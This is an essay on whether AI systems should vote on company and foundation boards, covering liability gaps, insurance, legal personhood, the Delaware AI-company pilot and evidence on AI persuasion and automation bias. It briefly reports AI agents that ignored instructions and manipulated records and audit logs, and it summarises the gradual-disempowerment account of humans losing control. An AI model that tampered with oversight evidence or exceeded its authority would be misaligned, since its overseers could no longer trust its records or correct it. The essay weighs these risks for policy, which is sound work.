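Nobody would answer for an AI system's vote the way a director answers for her own. The people around it would answer only for their own conduct, such as choosing it carelessly or following it without thinking. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ told Birchall that a bot cannot bear personal responsibility in law, and that nobody can vouch that it is "fit and proper" to sit on a board. This objection matters more because results seldom show whether a director voted well.

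### The accountability argument

The case for a bar can be set out in four steps:

1. Anyone who votes on a board should be personally responsible for that vote.
2. A voter is responsible only if other people can sue, disqualify, shame and remove that voter.
3. Nobody can do all of this to an AI system.
4. An AI system should therefore not vote.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

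The first premise applies to directors because they mostly decide what happens to other people's money. Shareholders vote on mergers without having to justify themselves to anyone, but they risk their own money. Stevelman and Haan (2019), in *Board Governance for the Twenty-First Century*, argue that directors answer for a company's choices through their consciences and sometimes through the law, and that human beings should carry this burden. Practice often falls short of that. Henderson (2013), in *Boards-R-Us*, points out that directors' votes are private and their decisions collective, so shareholders have trouble holding any one of them to account. This is a reason to publish votes, but it doesn't show that the premise is wrong.

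The second premise is weaker. A lawsuit can compensate people for a loss, disqualifying a director protects other companies, and the threat of shame or removal may make a director more careful. Each of these requires someone to hold responsible, but that need not be the voter. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a parked car, the owner can usually claim from the driver's employer. Someone else could answer for an AI system's vote in the same way. The premise therefore supports a rule that somebody must answer for every vote, but not a bar on AI votes.

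The third premise is mostly true. The exception is removal, since a company can switch off an AI system faster than it can dismiss a director. Disqualification is difficult because if a court banned version 4 of a system from all boards for five years, the vendor could release version 5 a month later, trained on nearly the same data. The court would probably do better to ban the vendor. Similarly, only the people and companies behind the software can be sued or shamed.

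### A ruinous acquisition, approved by four votes to three

Suppose a legislature has allowed AI systems to vote, and a company's board has six humans and one AI system. The board considers buying a rival for $300 million. Three humans and the AI system vote yes and the other three humans vote no, so the motion passes 4 to 3. Under present law, the AI system's vote would not count, and the motion would fail on a tie.

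A year later the rival's largest customer leaves, and the business is worth only $50 million. The customer's contract, which was in the board papers, allowed it to leave at a month's notice. The AI system did not mention this in its recorded reasons for its vote.

The AI system's vote was decisive, but so was each of the other three yes votes, because the motion would have failed if any one of the four had been missing. If all seven members are present and only one is an AI system, a motion needs at least three human votes to pass, so there will always be some humans to sue. If AI systems held four of the seven seats, a motion could pass with no human support.

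Shareholders could try to sue, on the company's behalf, the three directors who voted yes. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how hard it is, in disputes over whether a company should adopt AI, to get into court and then to prove a breach of duty. A director who read the contract and honestly thought the customer would stay would probably escape liability, because courts do not usually punish informed mistakes.

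A director who didn't read the contract because the AI system favoured the deal would be in more trouble. Petrin (2026) argues in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* that the provisions protecting directors who rely on experts do not cover AI tools. The courts' usual deference to business judgement would not protect a director who was not reasonably informed either. Petrin also discusses *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), which may be the first judgment to comment directly on directors' own use of AI. Australia's Federal Court said in that case that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment", though the remark was not part of its ruling.

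The three directors who voted against the deal would be hard to blame for it. Shareholders might still accuse them, along with the other directors, of failing to supervise the AI system, for example if they knew that it regularly overlooked contract terms and they told nobody. Such a claim is hard to win in Delaware. Petrin explains that directors are essentially safe unless they "utterly" failed to set up controls or "consciously" failed to monitor them, although the courts have become more open to such claims when the risk is central to the business.

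Shareholders who elected the system would not normally owe anyone a duty to choose well. If the directors chose it, a court would ask whether they took reasonable care. Suppose they had tested it on 40 past acquisitions, and it had identified the important contract terms in 38 of them. Choosing it would then hardly have been careless, even if it missed the term that mattered in the acquisition at issue.

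**The company.** Shareholders would gain little by suing the company, because any damages would come out of a business they already own. Outsiders are in a better position. The seller can keep the $300 million, and the company could not easily escape the deal by blaming its software. A tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible when a chatbot on the airline's website gave a customer incorrect information.

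The vendor's contract probably warns that the system can be wrong and requires the customer to check its output. According to the D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), liability for mishandling a third party's AI tool falls on the company and its directors and officers, not on the vendor.

The cases Petrin collects are less one-sided. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California indicated that a vendor may be liable when employers hand their hiring decisions to its software. But that ruling rested on discrimination law, which has no obvious equivalent for bad acquisitions. A vendor that advertised its system as fit to vote on acquisitions would presumably find it harder to defend itself in court than one that sold its system as a research tool.

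It is therefore possible that every human took reasonable care and the only careless act was the AI system's vote. If a seventh human director had voted yes without noticing the contract term, shareholders could at least have accused her of carelessness, but nobody is liable when a carefully chosen AI system casts the same vote.

Petrin calls such gaps "possible but likely rare", because harm can usually be traced to poor design, testing, selection or supervision. But he mainly discusses harm to outsiders, and the gaps may be more common when a board causes losses to its own company.

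He also identifies a gap for wrongs that require knowledge or intent. Suppose an email among the seller's documents showed that the rival had invented some of its sales, and the AI system had processed it but no human had read it. The board then told shareholders that the accounts were sound. None of the directors knew this was false, and in Delaware, as Stevelman and Haan explain, directors' liability for misleading shareholders can depend on whether they knew.

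### Human directors seldom pay either

If human directors never paid damages for their mistakes, shareholders would lose little when an AI system could not pay for its own. The second half of *Boards-R-Us*, which Henderson wrote with Stephen Bainbridge of the University of California, Los Angeles, comes close to saying this. It observes that directors are personally liable only "in the rarest and most extreme circumstances". Companies buy insurance for them, and Delaware lets a company exempt its directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty. Alces goes further in the *Wake Forest Law Review* and calls money spent on suing directors largely wasted.

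This weakens the accountability argument. The careless seventh director in the example might not have paid any of the $250 million loss. But she would have had to explain her vote, perhaps under oath, and might have lost her seats on other boards. Bainbridge estimates that a director's reputation could be worth several hundred thousand dollars a year, although he also cites evidence that it is not closely tied to past performance.

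A director's personal liability matters even when the director pays nothing, because directors' and officers' insurance generally pays only if an insured person faces a claim. If nobody is legally responsible for the AI system's vote, the insurer may owe the shareholders nothing.

The weak accountability of human directors would also be an odd reason to allow voters with no accountability. Someone who thinks directors face too few consequences could just as well propose stricter rules for them.

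### Making the appointing directors or an insurer pay

A legislature could close the gap by treating the AI system's vote as the vote of the directors who appointed it. A court would ask whether a reasonable director with the same papers could have voted the same way. If not, those directors would be liable even if they had chosen and supervised the system well.

But a director who had supported the appointment would be liable for the acquisition even if she had voted against it. Few directors would accept those terms, so the rule might work much like a ban. A strict liability version, which would apply even when no one was at fault, would make them guarantee every deal the system supported, including sensible risks that turned out badly. Petrin doubts that strict liability suits AI in general, because the risks vary so much between uses, but he accepts that it may suit particular ones.

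*Directors 'should be liable' for AI boardroom use* (Hinks, 2026) reports a milder proposal from two Italian professors. Directors would be liable unless they could show that they had understood AI's part in a decision and documented it. This would make it easier to sue the director who skipped the contract, but it would not cover the AI system's own vote if the human directors' records were in order.

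Compulsory insurance could cover that vote, provided the policy paid out whenever the vote was careless, even if no human was at fault. The price might be high. If an insurer expected one $250 million loss in every 200 years of service by such systems, it would need to charge each board $1.25 million a year, before its own costs and profit. By comparison, Stevelman and Haan put the total annual pay of Disney's board at about $3.5 million.

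No insurer has the data to know whether the figure of one loss in 200 years is roughly right. Insurers would also worry about many boards using the same model, because a single flaw could lead to dozens of claims at once. The insurer CFC says in *AI in executive roles* (2026) that directors' and officers' insurance is not suddenly out of date, but warns that rapid AI-driven decisions could cause larger losses than a single human error. Kole presumes that liability for an AI board member would fall on its developers, which would upend insurance designed for directors.

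An insurer could still provide some useful supervision by testing the system before covering it, and by charging more or refusing cover if it did badly. But if the acquisition failed, shareholders would get a payment and have no director to question about the vote.

### Letting a firm hold the seat

Bainbridge and Henderson would let a firm act as a company's board. Their proposal was not designed for AI, but it is probably the most promising reply to the accountability argument because it provides a defendant that can pay damages.

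Henderson thinks the natural-person rule affects part-time directors much as a law requiring every lawyer to work alone would affect lawyers. Under such a law, clients would have to hire lawyers one by one, and the lawyers could not share risks or build up a firm's reputation. The proposal would let shareholders instead elect a board service provider, whose staff would do the board's work. Companies could still keep a traditional board.

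Bainbridge gives several reasons why such a firm might be more accountable than individual directors. Courts seem reluctant to make individuals pay huge sums for a badly handled merger, and might be more willing to make a firm pay because it can spread the loss among its owners. Serious misconduct could also lead to two lawsuits, one by the client company against the firm and another by the firm's shareholders against the firm's own directors. A bad decision would also put the whole firm's reputation at risk.

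If a provider used an AI system to make the decision in the example, the shareholders could sue the provider for the decision itself, and the provider could not defend itself by saying that its staff had chosen good software. The law would also have to ensure that the provider could pay, because it might otherwise set up a separate subsidiary for each client and leave only $10,000 in each. Requiring minimum capital or insurance would solve this problem.

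Stevelman and Haan object to the proposal because the provider's employees would owe their duties to the provider and not to the client company, and because a provider that served two companies might give better business opportunities to the one in which it owned more shares. They also fear that only a few providers would serve most large companies. They add that courts now judge directors' care partly by how the board deliberated, and that deliberation would move inside the provider. A complete log of an AI system's written reasons might help, but those reasons would not necessarily explain what had produced its answer.

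Bainbridge and Henderson's proposal also gives more support to a firm that takes over the whole board than to one that holds a single seat for its AI system. In the original version, the provider replaces the entire board. According to Stevelman and Haan, Bainbridge and Henderson themselves concluded that a board combining humans with an outside firm is probably unworkable. However, British law already allows a company to sit beside a human director, so a mixed board is at least legally possible.

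### Making the AI system a legal person

If an AI system were a legal person, shareholders could sue it directly. In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Andrew Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, points out that only a human aged at least 18 can be a company director in Australia. But he also notes that the European Union has "flirted with" legal personhood for AI and that some academics advocate it.

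Winning a lawsuit against an AI system would be worth little if the system owned nothing. The law could require it to hold $250 million, but the company or the vendor would have to provide the money. They could instead cover claims through insurance or a guarantee, without the law creating a new kind of legal person.

Petrin thinks lawmakers could create such a status but should avoid it unless it brings clear benefits. They would have to decide what standard of care applies to an AI system, what counts as its state of mind and how to punish it. The people behind the system might also use it to avoid liability. If there is a gap in accountability, he would rather treat the system as the company's agent, much like an employee, so that the company answers for what the system does.

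That would help an outsider whom the AI system had harmed, but not the shareholders in the example, because the company that would have to pay is the one that lost the money. When a board ruins its own company, the shareholders need someone other than the company to sue. The same problem applies to Petrin's longer-term forecast that the law will focus less on managers' personal faults and more on the company as a whole.

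The accountability argument is therefore strong where nobody with money has agreed to answer for the AI system's vote, but much weaker where a properly funded firm or insurer has. Even then, payment can't meet the objection that a person should have to explain the decision and live with it.

### Who could sue for a foundation

A foundation has no shareholders, so fewer people can bring a claim. Suppose an AI system casts the deciding vote on a medical foundation's $20 million grant to a laboratory that closes within a year. The patients the money might otherwise have helped have lost something, but nobody knows who they are.

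The foundation itself could sue, but its trustees would have to authorise this, and they may be the people who appointed the AI system. A trustee who had opposed the grant might sue the others. In the United States, the state attorney general can usually act for the public, while donors and possible beneficiaries often have no right to sue. The law in England and Wales is somewhat more generous. A person with an interest in the charity may bring proceedings there, but normally needs permission from the court or from the Charity Commission, which regulates charities.

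Proposed remedies such as insurance and a well-funded provider are useful only if somebody brings a claim, and an attorney general with thousands of charities to oversee may never hear about one bad grant. A foundation that wanted an AI system to vote could use its founding document to give a named outside body the right to inspect the system's votes and sue over them.

Foundation trustees already escape most lawsuits for the same reasons, so replacing one with an AI system might make little difference to the money recovered. But where lawsuits are rare, a foundation depends more on its trustees' consciences and concern for their reputations. An AI system's vote would remove one of those safeguards without replacing it, so the accountability argument for a bar is stronger for foundations than for companies.

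## What else speaks for or against a bar, and what lies between a ban and a free choice?

Even if an insurer agreed to cover losses from an AI system's careless votes, someone would still have to choose the system, write its instructions and decide when to update it. That person may have more influence over the vote than any director. This is probably the best argument for a bar after accountability. The other arguments are more evenly balanced, and several apply to AI advice almost as much as to AI votes.

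### Whoever controls the system may control the vote

In *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, Enriques and Zetzsche (2020) argue that software does not remove conflicts of interest, because the person who selects or controls it may have one. A company's technology chief usually reports to the chief executive or the finance chief, so managers would normally help choose the system that supervised them. Suppliers would know this and design products that managers liked.

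In their example, software could compare every executive pay package in an industry and still recommend the one that best suited the people in charge of the process.

Suppose a board of six humans and one AI system considers a $10 million bonus for the chief executive. The humans split three to three, the AI system votes against, and the motion fails. The chief executive's IT department then installs the supplier's latest update, and at the next meeting the system votes in favour. Perhaps nobody intended this, but the directors would have trouble finding out whether the new version had better judgement or was just more likely to approve bonuses.

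Human directors can have this problem too, since a chief executive may influence who joins the board and who stays. A company could also take control of the AI system away from the chief executive by having the independent directors choose it, keep the same version for a year and record every change to its instructions. That would help, but it would also give those directors something close to an extra vote.

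Armour and Eidenmüller (2020), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, are more optimistic about conflicts of interest, because human managers pursue their own interests, whereas an algorithm pursues exactly the goal it has. They therefore expect the main question to be which goal to set. German law, for example, requires the management board to act in the company's best interests, which leaves the board wide discretion. Someone programming that duty would have to decide how much the share price matters, and over how many years. They ask whether a company without human directors should be able to run a nuclear power station mainly to raise its share price in the short term.

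The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because whoever sets the goal has the power that worries Enriques and Zetzsche. Both predate current language models, which can work from an instruction as vague as "act in the company's best interests". Someone still has to choose the goal, but a vague instruction leaves more of that choice to the firm that trained the model.

The same people could bias an AI adviser. Enriques and Zetzsche warn that executives could control directors who rely on software without the directors suspecting it, because a machine that seems objective is harder to question than a self-interested human. But directors who become suspicious can ignore an adviser, whereas an AI board member's vote would count until someone took it away.

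### The same mistake on many boards

Suppose 200 boards each have one member who reviews contracts, and each reviewer has a 5% chance of misunderstanding a new type of clause. If the reviewers are humans who make their mistakes independently, about ten boards will get it wrong, and very rarely more than 20. If all 200 boards use the same AI model, the average is still ten, but there is a 95% chance that no board gets it wrong and a 5% chance that they all do.

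A single company might not care about the difference. A pension fund with shares in all 200 certainly would.

Companies that use different products may still share a flaw. Enriques and Zetzsche report that developers have trained many compliance tools on half a million public emails from about 150 people, mostly senior managers, at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron was unusually badly run, so its emails are a poor guide to what happens at most other companies.

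Human directors also make the same mistakes, especially when they read the same newspapers and hire the same consultants. A supplier that discovers an error in its model can correct it on every board at once, which nobody can do with 200 directors. A bar on votes would not prevent shared errors, because all 200 boards could still ask the same model for advice. The risk of shared errors is at least as strong a reason to use a variety of models as it is to bar them from voting.

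### Current systems may exceed their authority

An AI system with a board seat might do more than vote. If it could send email, for example, it might give staff instructions the directors had never approved.

*AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an article by the Canadian law firm Fasken, mentions reports of AI agents that ignored instructions and manipulated records and audit logs. It asks how anyone can check that a system is complying if the system can influence the evidence. On a board, that evidence could include the minutes.

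An AI voter could be much more limited than these agents. It could read the board papers, vote for or against, and give its reasons, without access to email, bank accounts or the minutes. It would then have few opportunities to exceed its authority, but it would also lose much of its advantage over a human director, since it couldn't look at the order book or ask for a missing document. The objection therefore applies most to the most useful systems.

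This argument also applies to current systems. Better ones may follow their instructions more reliably, so it supports a bar that lawmakers review from time to time rather than a permanent one.

### Whether people would accept the result

Suppose a housing association's board votes four to three to close a care home, and one of the four votes for closure comes from an AI system. The residents' families might have accepted the same decision from seven people who had visited the home. But they would want to know why software had a vote, and they might not be satisfied to hear that it had read all the documents.

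Enriques and Zetzsche also argue that any highly political matter requires humans to deal with humans. Their example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which had to answer to several committees of Congress after it opened accounts that its customers had not asked for. But a board with six humans and one AI system could still send a human to a congressional hearing.

There is some evidence that elected politicians dislike the idea of AI systems with legal standing. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill on AI consciousness by 94 votes to 2. According to Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), the sponsor of the Ohio bill believes that humans, made in the image of God, differ fundamentally from any synthetic intelligence. He also wants courts to be able to hold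 a human responsible instead of "some machine that somebody hid behind". These politicians were considering personhood and marriage as well as company boards, so their votes are weak evidence of what shareholders would accept.

Opinions may change too. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, point out that the modern corporation and the public benefit corporation both met opposition before they became common. That is true, but they chose only examples that succeeded. An organisation can ask its members whether they would accept an AI vote.

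### Many small transfers of authority

A board might appoint an AI adviser in 2027 and give it one vote out of seven in 2029. It might add a second system in 2031 because the first had done well, and by 2035 AI systems might hold four of the seven votes. Each step could be sensible on its own, but together they would give AI systems control of the company without anyone having decided to do that.

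Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control without any AI system seizing power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, that need weakens, and formal controls such as elections and consumer choice may weaken too. The effects can also spread, for example when companies that no longer need many workers use their money to influence governments.

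Armour and Eidenmüller suggest that if algorithms ran companies better than humans did, companies with human directors would fall behind, and competition would eventually make them switch. Enriques and Zetzsche (2020), in *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana*, accept that handing control to machines might solve the main problems of corporate governance, but add that humans would by then have more pressing worries.

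Critics doubt that people would lose control if AI systems did what their owners wanted. They argue that shareholders could ask a system to warn them when their influence was shrinking, and could vote to remove it. This argument is good when a company can afford to go back to human directors. It is weaker if competitors have done well without human directors, because shareholders may then see the danger and still decide that acting on it would cost too much.

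Barring AI votes would address only a small part of the problem, because a company whose human directors approve whatever the software recommends has given up as much control as one with four AI directors. But a ban is easier to defend than a limit of one AI director, since a board that is happy with its first will ask why it can't have a second.

### An AI system has time to read everything

Few directors will read all of a 600-page packet sent a week before a meeting, and probably none will compare its figures with the company's accounts. An AI system can do both, and if it has direct access to company records, it doesn't have to rely on the managers' version of events. Heminway (2026), in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, praises an article by the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li that suggests an AI agent could work effectively in a decision-making role much like a human director's.

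Enriques and Zetzsche doubt that software would free directors from their dependence on managers. As long as managers control the data and the code, they can decide what information the system receives. A finance director who wants to hide a loss can keep it out of the database. The loss would be harder to hide if the system also received statements directly from the company's bank, but somebody would have to insist on this.

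They also argue that a board cannot learn from past data whether to enter a new market or keep its chief executive, and that such decisions need human judgement. This argument was more convincing in 2020, when they were partly arguing against software that followed fixed rules. Current language models can discuss a vague question at length, but the tests so far don't show whether they would exercise good judgement on a real board.

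The bigger weakness of this argument is that the system doesn't need a vote to read. If it finds that two sets of accounts differ by $40 million, it can tell the directors. Its vote would matter only if the directors were still almost evenly divided after hearing the warning.

### An open vote may be better than hidden reliance

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a legal identity makes an AI system's conduct visible and traceable. One could argue similarly for giving one a board vote. If directors are going to follow an AI system anyway, it may be better to record its vote than to let them consult it privately and present its answer as their own. The Norwegian survey suggests that private use is already common.

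But the record of an AI's vote does not show who wrote the system's instructions or which documents it had read. Giving an AI a seat on the board also would not stop directors from consulting other chatbots at home. Requiring directors to disclose AI advice would reveal more, and it would not require giving an AI a vote.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez defend a proposal to let Delaware companies test AI managers, which also shows that legal status does not guarantee openness to the public. According to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, the draft law would exempt many of the records that these companies give the state from its freedom of information law, so regulators might be able to trace an AI system's conduct while the public could not.

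### Owners should be free to choose

Suppose three sisters own and run a bakery together, and they want an AI system as a fourth board member to stop them from arguing. It is hard to see why the law should forbid this, since they would lose their own money if the system voted badly.

The traditional case for requiring human directors rests on transparency and accountability, and Armour and Eidenmüller call it "weak". They point out that most countries already let a company, rather than a human, manage certain partnerships as the general partner. They would instead protect outsiders through rules on a company's permitted goals and compulsory insurance.

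The argument is much less persuasive for a large company. A founder with 51% of the votes can agree to an AI director on behalf of the other shareholders, and may write its instructions herself. Employees, lenders and neighbours have no say. Armour and Eidenmüller themselves describe a fleet in which each self-driving taxi belongs to a separate company run by software. If a taxi injured a pedestrian, its company might have little more than the car to pay with, so the owner would risk little.

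The sisters would not lose much from a bar, either. They could agree to vote as the AI system advised whenever they disagreed with one another, as long as each remained free to change her mind. This makes the bar less of a burden, but also easy for a board to get around.

### A ban may outlast its reasons

AI Frontiers calls the American bills against AI legal status premature and favors keeping options open. It counts such bills in 12 states since 2022. The Regulatory Review objects that every such law permanently closes the question of AI personhood.

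A legislature could later repeal a ban, but legislatures are often slow to return to a subject, and a ban that made sense for the models of 2026 might still be in force in 2050. The existing rules that directors must be human show how this can happen. Legislators passed them without AI in mind, and they now bar AI systems from serving as directors.

An easy way to reduce this risk is to have a ban expire after, say, five years unless the legislature renews it. Lawmakers would then have to look at how the technology had changed. A law allowing AI directors can also outlast its reasons, because companies that had them would lobby to keep them, so an expiry date makes sense for either choice.

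Lawmakers can also ban AI directors without deciding whether AI systems are conscious. The Ohio and Missouri bills combine the two subjects, so they are harder to support for someone who wants humans to run companies but is unsure about AI consciousness.

### Six possible rules

Lawmakers, or an organisation writing its own bylaws, could choose from at least six rules. In most countries, the law would have to change before a company could use any rule that lets an AI system's vote count.

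| Rule | Objections it meets | Objections it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Full bar on votes and vetoes | Control of the vote, unreliable systems, public acceptance | Hidden reliance, owners' freedom, outlasting its reasons |
| Bar, with disclosure of AI advice | The same, and much of the hidden reliance | Owners' freedom, biased advice, shared errors |
| Votes on listed matters only | The largest losses, difficulty of checking results | Control of the vote, disputes over the list |
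| Votes that can never be decisive | Control of the vote, unreliable systems | Pressure on human directors, misleading appearances |
| Supervised pilot | Lack of evidence, a ban without end | Harm during the pilot, pressure to make it permanent |
| Owner consent | Owners' freedom | Harm to outsiders, shared errors, gradual transfer |

A full bar has to cover vetoes and casting votes as well as ordinary votes, or a company could give an AI the power to reject investments, as VITAL had. It also needs a careful definition of AI. The Ohio General Assembly's bill counts software that uses "rules-based logic" as AI if it can simulate a humanlike function such as problem solving. If a bar on vetoes used that definition, a court might have to decide whether it outlawed an ordinary safeguard, such as a simple program that blocks dividends when a company's cash falls below $5 million.

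KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that the Missouri Chamber of Commerce thought unclear terms in a similar bill would invite lawsuits and discourage investment. The Chamber represents businesses that might prefer no law at all, but the bill's supporters would lose nothing by making the definition clearer.

A bar in one state may also send companies elsewhere. Armour and Eidenmüller expect governments to compete by offering lax rules, and note that the Cayman Islands did not require any director to be human. The risk looks small so far, because Delaware requires human directors and, according to Quinn, more than two thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, are registered there.

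A **bar with disclosure** would also require directors to tell one another when they had used AI to form a view on a motion. It keeps most of the benefit of a system that reads everything, because the board can still hear what the system found. The main risk is that disclosure becomes too routine to be informative. If the minutes of every meeting state only that "some members used AI tools", they won't show that five of the seven directors asked the same system the same question.

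**Votes on listed matters.** A board might let an AI system vote on which bank should hold the organization's spare cash, but not on mergers, executive pay, appointments or the renewal of the system's own contract. Someone could later check whether the chosen bank had paid more interest than the others. But managers would have a reason to describe decisions in ways that put them on the list or kept them off it. And if a matter is narrow enough for an AI vote to be safe, the board could probably delegate it to a finance director under written limits, so it is unclear what the vote would add.

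**Votes that can never be decisive.** Giving an AI system a vote that can never decide the outcome is harder than it sounds. On the board of five humans and one AI system described earlier, if the humans support a motion by three to two, the system can block it by voting against it and making a tie. Requiring a majority of the humans as well as a majority of all six would not change that.

The only way to ensure that the AI system's vote never changes the result is to count the human votes alone and record the system's answer beside them. The system's vote then serves only as advice, which seems to be how Samruk-Kazyna uses SKAI. A clear "for" or "against" is easier to check later than pages of considerations, but outsiders may think the vote counts, and directors who see it beforehand may feel they have to agree.

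**Owner consent** could mean consent from every owner or from a majority. Unanimous consent suits the three sisters but is practically impossible in a company with thousands of shareholders. Majority consent is possible there, but it leaves the minority with an AI director they didn't want, though annual renewal would help a little. Large investors such as JPMorgan already use AI to guide their votes, so one AI system might help decide whether another gets a seat.

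Of the six rules, a bar with disclosure answers the most objections. Adding an expiry date would address the worry that the bar might stay in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. The rule still would not satisfy anyone who believes that owners have a right to choose their own directors, human or not.

### What a supervised pilot could show

Delaware is considering a supervised pilot of companies run by AI. In its annual report, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) described plans for a regulatory sandbox, which would test AI agents and their use in corporate governance under relaxed rules. A draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new legal form, the artificial intelligence company. To pass, it would need votes from three fifths of the members of each house. Nobody had introduced it by 19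 November 2026, according to Quinn, but legislators may consider it when they return in January 2027.

Fasken describes how the pilot would work. Each company would have an owner, either a human or another company, and an AI agent as its manager. It would not need directors or employees. A committee of state officials would decide which companies could take part, and each would have to:

- hold a minimum amount of capital
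- tell business partners that they were dealing with an autonomous entity
- have limits on its activities built into the software, which would check each action against them beforehand
- keep a detailed log for regulators to review.

Most tests would last no more than 24 months, and the law itself would expire after 36 months unless the legislature extended it.

Supporters argue that AI systems will do business anyway, so regulators should watch them closely now rather than let them move abroad. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, says in WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* that the state would be irresponsible to ignore the idea. The law professor David Hoffman has called the idea "a solution in search of a problem". Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia sees no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies could cause.

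The safeguards may also be out of date. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, distrusts them because much of the drafting preceded public knowledge of recent security breaches. He also thinks protecting owners from liability would encourage them to use riskier models.

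Some of the pilot's supporters have a financial interest in it. Fees and taxes from companies registered in Delaware bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Fasken reports that the Secretary of State has cited extra income as one reason for the proposal. She announced it with John Nay, whose firm, Norm Ai, sells AI legal services. The state paid the firm $10,000 for consulting in September 2026, and a law that created a new class of AI-run companies could bring it far more business.

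The pilot would provide little evidence about AI votes on ordinary boards, because its companies would have no human directors for the AI system to outvote. A separate pilot could test this, but it would produce evidence slowly. If 20 boards each added an AI member for two years and voted on 40 motions a year, they would vote on 1,600 motions in total. If the human members were divided closely enough for the AI system's vote to decide 1% of those motions, the pilot would produce 16 decisive votes. That is far too few to show whether the system improved decisions, though it might be enough to reveal an obvious danger.

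A pilot that recorded the AI system's answers without counting them as votes would produce the same 1,600 answers at less risk. Lawmakers could learn most of what they needed from it before allowing any AI vote to count, though it would not show how directors behave when the AI system's vote is real.

### Where a foundation needs a different rule

The argument from owners' freedom hardly applies to foundations, because they have no owners. A shareholder who dislikes an AI director can often sell her shares, but a patient who depends on a medical foundation's grants has no shares to sell. A rule requiring owner consent would in practice let the trustees decide whether to share their power with software. A foundation would need permission from someone else, such as the public authority that oversees charities, before giving an AI system a vote.

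An association with members is closer to a company, because its members can vote on whether to accept an AI board member and can replace the board if they regret it. But the members may not represent the people the association exists to help, so a tenants' group whose members are all tenants has a better claim to decide for itself than a charity whose members are mostly donors.

One argument for AI votes is stronger for foundations than for companies. Human trustees sometimes drift towards causes that interest them more, but a living founder could leave detailed instructions for an AI system, which might follow her wishes long after her friends had left the board. However, instructions can become outdated as circumstances change. If a founder had left money in 1950 to treat polio in her city, a system that followed her instructions closely might keep voting for polio clinics after vaccination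 had nearly eliminated the disease there. Someone would have to update the instructions, and that person would have much of the control that the founder had tried to keep.

Foundations face less competitive pressure than companies to replace their trustees with AI, since a foundation with a large endowment can survive for decades without being especially efficient. The pressure is more likely to come from a shortage of volunteers. A small charity that has looked for a treasurer for a year may be tempted to give the seat to software. It could instead let the software prepare the accounts and leave the seat empty until it finds a person, provided it still has enough trustees for a quorum.

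## How can an advisory-only role be designed and enforced?

Software can enforce most of an advisory-only role, because an AI system without the tools to vote, sign, pay or give instructions cannot do any of those things. The role also needs rules for the directors, because software cannot make them think for themselves. If they approve whatever the system recommends, it has more power than a single vote would have given it.

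### How persuasive an AI adviser can be

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

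AI was also more persuasive when money was involved. People who had earned a £1 bonus could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI system increased it by 21 pence.

The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

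Directors may be harder to persuade than online volunteers. The AI systems' advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, and the researchers had told the systems to persuade, which a board would not normally do. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But a board may vote an hour after hearing the advice, before the effect has had much time to fade.

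### How readily people follow wrong advice

An adviser can influence decisions without being persuasive if people accept its answers without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced ones from 80% to 20%. A board might similarly come to trust an AI adviser that was right about ten routine matters, and then accept its bad advice on an acquisition.

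Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports similar results from Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave. Participants solved reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot secretly programmed to give either correct answers or confident wrong ones. People working alone got about 46% right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Accuracy rose to 71% when the chatbot was right and fell to 31% when it was wrong. In the first of three experiments, people who opened the chat followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half its answers were wrong.

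Other studies have found much less automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared how 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and 702 young members of the public identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8% of the time, and the public 18%. Both groups made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, much more often.

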